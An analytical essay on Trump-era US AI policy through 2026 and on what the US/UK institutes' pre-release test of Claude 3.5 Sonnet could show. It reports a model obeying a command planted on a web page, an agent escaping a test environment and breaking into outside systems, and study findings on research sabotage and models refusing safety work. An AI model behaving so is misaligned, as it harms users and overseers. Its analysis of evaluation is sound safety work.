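In *AI #90*, in mid-November 2024, Mowshowitz set two main tests for Trump. The first was what he would do with the executive order. Mowshowitz thought repealing it without replacing its core would be a grim sign, especially if Trump also closed the US AISI. A narrower order that kept the reporting rules and the institute's main work would be a great sign, and leaving the order unchanged would fall somewhere in between.

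Mowshowitz's second test was what Trump would do with the institute. If Trump closed it without an equally credible replacement, Mowshowitz would take that to mean Trump opposed safety because Biden had favored it. He would be fine with Trump telling its staff to fight "woke AI" as long as they kept testing models. He also planned to watch skilled immigration and tariffs on AI chips for signs of how much Trump wanted America to win.

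| Event | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order | Does he replace its core? | No |
| June 2025: the US AISI becomes CAISI | Does he close the institute or redirect it? | Redirected |
| December 2025: order against state AI laws | Neither | A step against regulation that the tests did not cover |
| May 2026: new testing agreements | Does testing before release survive? | Yes |
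| June 2026: order on voluntary access before release | Does he replace the core? | Partly, more than 16 months late |
| June 2026: export controls on Anthropic's models | Neither | Stricter than anything in the 2023 order |

The Trump administration failed the first test by dropping the duty to report, but passed the second by keeping the government's testers, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mowshowitz had expected the two results to match because he treated both as signs of one attitude toward safety. A voluntary testing body was easier to reconcile with a light-touch policy than mandatory reporting was.

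The December order shows how strong that policy still was a year into Trump's term. It aimed to override or penalize burdensome state rules so that the country would win the AI race, according to the law firm DWT (2025). But opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, delayed the order after a draft leaked, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). Unlike the draft, the final version put limits on its call for a federal law to override state ones.

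### The change of 2026

In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The order created a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Cameron (2026) reported the change under the headline *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

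Within two weeks the administration went much further and barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, called the ban chaotic. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, initially only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

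Stratfor's analysts warned that such limits could let Chinese competitors win. AE Studio had cited the race with China to win Republicans over to AI safety, but others were now citing it to oppose a Republican government's restrictions. The technology industry had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and some in it had begun to miss Biden's policies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

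The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner listed basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The secrecy is also a political problem, since outsiders who can't read the rules have no good way to tell whether officials held up a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

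Trump's team still preferred deals to laws. On September 29 the White House announced an accord with the industry, and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December this group had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. SB 1047 would have required such audits by law.

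In Congress, support for binding rules comes from both parties but leans Democratic. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September. Three Democrats and three Republicans introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Its leading Republican, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined the revised version by December 4.

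*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared that revision with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release, which would in effect write Trump's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three has become law.

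### Persuasion or the models themselves

The timing suggests that the models' growing abilities did more than persuasion to change Republican policy. AE Studio was briefing Republicans in 2024, but Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and was still attacking state AI laws that December. In June 2026 he asked to see models before release, in an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The Brennan Center interpreted the order as recognizing that the government had to get involved.

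Events also put pressure on Congress. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face (Tech Policy Press, 2026). This happened too late to explain the June order, but it helps explain the autumn bills. In September ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts when they asked the Senate for mandatory standards. The signatories ranged from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

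Persuasion may still have affected how officials understood events. The June measures followed the national security reasoning that AE Studio said had worked in its meetings, and people who had already heard the arguments may have reacted faster. The public record does not connect those meetings to any decision, so how much faster is unknown. Mowshowitz's guess that Trump might change course in response to events has proved more accurate than AE Studio's belief that Republicans would never accept a significant sacrifice for safety. The critic who offered ten to one had joked that Republicans are "more flexible than reality", and by the summer of 2026 a Republican administration was delaying American models during a race with China.

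## What the government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could and could not show

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but kept the government institute that tests AI models. That institute and its British counterpart published detailed methods and scores from their first joint test, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the test gives a fair idea of what their work can establish.

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers can measure what a model is able to do, such as break into a computer, and check whether its safeguards hold when a user asks for something harmful. The US AISI and UK AISI did both for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only Anthropic could approve its release. The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

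### How the institutes ran the test

Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period before it released the model on October 22, 2024. The official summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes "separate but complementary tests". Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. The news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), and called the testing parallel.

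The institutes told Anthropic their initial findings before the release. The public did not see any findings until November 19, four weeks after the model became available to everyone.

The testers also ran many of the tasks on three reference models: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model is no better at a dangerous task than one people already use, its release probably adds little danger. But many small improvements could add up to a large one. For this reason, Anthropic's safety policy at the time barred the company from using other companies' models as an excuse, as a LessWrong commenter had pointed out in June.

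### The tasks and scores

These are the main results. They describe models that developers have long since overtaken.

| Test | Size | New Sonnet | Best reference model | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions (US) | 1,166 questions | Below experts on three of five sets | Similar overall | PhD-level experts |
| Hacking challenges (US) | 40 challenges | 32.5% | 35% | Fastest team's solving time |
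| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 29 challenges | 90% | 82% | Experts' difficulty ratings |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 14 challenges | 36% | 29% | Experts' difficulty ratings |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 9 tasks | 57% | 48% | Best human result counts as 100% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 6 groups of tasks | 66% | 64% | Time an expert needs |
| General reasoning (UK) | 6 groups of tasks | 47% | 35% | Time an expert needs |
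| Machine learning (UK) | 2 groups of tasks | 5% | 0% | Time an expert needs |

The biology questions came from LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The new Sonnet did clearly worse than the experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting lab procedures and reading scientific figures, but matched them at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts with analysis software and much worse without it. The UK AISI did not publish its biology findings, and the American questions did not cover knowledge of biological weapons.

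For the hacking tests, both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from security competitions in which a player has to find a weakness in a practice computer system to reach a short piece of hidden text, the "flag". The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the tools it could use. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out in an isolated environment and returned the result. This repeated until the model submitted the flag or ran out of steps.

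Each model had ten attempts at a challenge, and the challenge counted as solved in the main score if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would be credited with solving the challenge about 65% of the time. This rule suits hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again.

None of the four models solved any of the 16 American challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. On the British set, the new Sonnet completed most tasks suited to someone like a software engineer with no security training, and about a third of those suited to a person with one to three years in the field. Real attackers would work alongside a model, so British experts also helped it with three challenges it had failed alone, but it still failed all three.

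In the American tests of AI development, the model had to improve a machine-learning program, such as one that identifies sea animals in underwater photographs. The program's starting performance counted as 0%. The best reference model scored 48% according to the official summary, but 46% according to the detailed results. The British tasks would take an expert between five minutes and 20 hours, and included fixing faulty servers and finding bugs in a training run.

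Both institutes found that people could routinely get around the built-in safeguards of the version they tested, as earlier research had found with other models.

### How much the scores can support

Many of the gaps between models were too small to mean much. The new Sonnet solved 13 of the American hacking challenges, and the best reference model solved 14. On the British apprentice-level challenges, the new Sonnet solved five and the best reference model four. The new Sonnet's lead over the June version in improving machine-learning programs looks larger, but the institute used only nine tasks and did not find the difference statistically significant.

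The British software score is an average of six groups of tasks, so one group can change it considerably. In one group, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals users' access keys. The new Sonnet succeeded 20% of the time and the June version 50%. Without that group, the new Sonnet would average about 75% and the June version about 66%, a gap of nine points instead of two. The new Sonnet's lower score on this task may not mean it was less skilled, because a refusal would count as a failure. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reported a much clearer improvement in coding. The new version fixed 49.0% of a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 33.4% for the June version.

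The institutes listed many limits of their own tests. They had little time, tried few ways of setting up the model, and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They expected users to find techniques that the testers had missed. The British tests included few hard tasks and left out some hacking skills, such as tricking people into giving up access. In some British results, data problems might have led to technical faults being counted as failures by the model.

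Most of these limits make a model look weaker than it is. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or tools. But more steps alone would probably not have helped the new Sonnet much on the American hacking challenges, since halving the number of steps lowered its score by less than one percentage point. Some public tasks may have been in the models' training data, which would instead raise the models' scores. The UK AISI found slightly lower scores on its private challenges but had too few tasks to tell why.

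The institutes had also tuned their setup mainly for the two versions of Claude, which could exaggerate the new model's lead over OpenAI's models. They did this on purpose because they would rather overstate an increase in danger than miss one.

### METR's separate evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, also tested the new Sonnet before its release. It published its report on January 31, 2025, more than three months after the release, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*.

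METR put more work than the institutes into comparing the model with people. *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk that included early results for the new Sonnet, described AI research tasks with unusual twists so that a memorized solution would not help. One task was to build a language model without using division or exponentiation. Human experts had spent about 44 days in total on such tasks, which let METR compare their progress with a model's hour by hour. The institutes relied partly on results from public competitions, which they called a rough guide to typical human performance.

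The two evaluations were not fully independent. The UK AISI adapted just over half of its groups of software and reasoning tasks from METR's, and took most of its estimates of how long the tasks take humans from METR.

METR's tests do seem to have distinguished the two versions of Sonnet. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, level with the June Sonnet on autonomy tasks and below the October one. By February 2025, then, anyone could download a model about as capable on these tasks as one Anthropic had released eight months earlier. Tests of Anthropic's safeguards provide no information about a model that people can run and modify themselves.

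### What the forum said about access

The joint report seems to have drawn little discussion on LessWrong. Mowshowitz had already covered the October upgrade in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, where he quoted METR's announcement of its own test. A reader of the version on Don't Worry About the Vase quoted Anthropic's sentence about the joint test. Most of the discussion was about the model's confusing name and its new ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor.

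Mowshowitz worried that text on a web page could give the model instructions its user never intended. Soon after the release, someone showed the model reading a command on a website and running it. The institutes' agents worked through text commands instead of a screen, so the published scores can't be used to judge the feature that most interested the forum.

Forum members had discussed testers' access in more detail in June 2024, when the UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US AISI. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the British testers had probably received "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and because it described its techniques for getting around the model's refusals as internal. He thought a shallow test was better than none, but that users with more time and better methods might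 later find dangerous abilities the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

His evidence was indirect and concerned the June model. The institutes said only that their access to the October model was limited in time, so it is unclear whether they could work with a version that did not refuse requests.

That difference greatly affects what a test can rule out. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's o1, a METR evaluator explained that testers can't try every prompt, so they need some advantage over ordinary users before they can say that a model lacks an ability. This could be a version without refusals or permission to train the model further, but the evaluator said developers rarely grant either. METR's experience with o1-preview suggests that time matters too, since a few days of extra work substantially improved the model's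 performance.

Commenters on the June model also questioned when a company should have to test a model. Anthropic planned to run its full set of safety tests once a model passed four times the "effective compute" of an earlier one. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. The June Sonnet was below that threshold, but it solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal coding test, compared with 38% for the company's previous best model. One commenter thought a jump of that size should probably require an evaluation, regardless of the model's effective compute.

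### Whether a voluntary test protects anyone

The Center for AI Policy, which wanted Congress to establish the US AISI in law, was alarmed by the results of the joint test. It argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and the company would delay its next version. Anthropic had the institutes' findings and released the model anyway. The group also noted that Anthropic had a better reputation for safety than its competitors, which might be taking larger risks.

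The comparison with a recall is weak because nobody had decided in advance which score would be too high, and the institutes did not say that the model was dangerous. The group also made the biology results sound worse than they were. The new Sonnet outperformed the experts only on sequence questions, and only with extra software. Anthropic, applying its own policy, found no signs of catastrophic risk in the model's ability to use a computer. But the group was right that no outsider could have acted if the results had been worse. SB 1047 would have changed this by barring developers from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

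Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that the institutes found faults in their own tools, saw where their tasks were too easy, and could build better tests for later models. A government that waited for legal powers before testing would have had to learn all this when the models were more dangerous. Early results also let a developer fix a problem before release, although the developer can ignore those results.

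METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its tests of GPT-4 and an early Claude had not provided meaningful oversight. It had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to publish what it found, and lacked the access for a proper evaluation. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release. The joint test improved on one of these points, since both institutes published results.

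Even a test with legal force would come too late for some dangers if it took place just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and that a developer's staff may use it for months before the public does. During that time, a model that pursued its own goals could sabotage research inside the company. METR still considered testing before release necessary, but it wanted developers to also test earlier, no later than when their staff begin to use a model widely, and to tell the public more about unreleased models.

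### From o1 to Claude Mythos 5.1

The joint test set a precedent at first. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint test, this time of OpenAI's o1. It covered the same three kinds of ability but not safeguards, and security specialists from two other US agencies reviewed the hacking attempts. o1 solved 45% of the 40 American challenges, and the best reference model solved 35%. On the British challenges, o1 did no better than the best reference model at apprentice level and worse at the easier level. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that struggled to use tools, so they changed their setup to help it recover from errors. They made no claim about how the released version would perform.

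The UK AISI has since begun to test alignment, which the 2024 exercise left out. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four much newer models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, looking for attempts to sabotage safety research. It confirmed none, though two of the models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety-related work. The models could not reliably distinguish the test from real coding sessions, which makes it less likely that they behaved well only because they knew someone was watching. The testers could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. In 2024 the institutes had tested whether Sonnet could fix a faulty training run at all, and it almost always failed.

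Tests have improved, but government testers still don't get access to every model. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that the decision had caused concern in the British government. The institute could request access but not require it. In June 2024, a commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had advised readers to assume that a company would drop its safety promises if they became hard or costly to keep, unless someone could sue it or a regulator could fine it.
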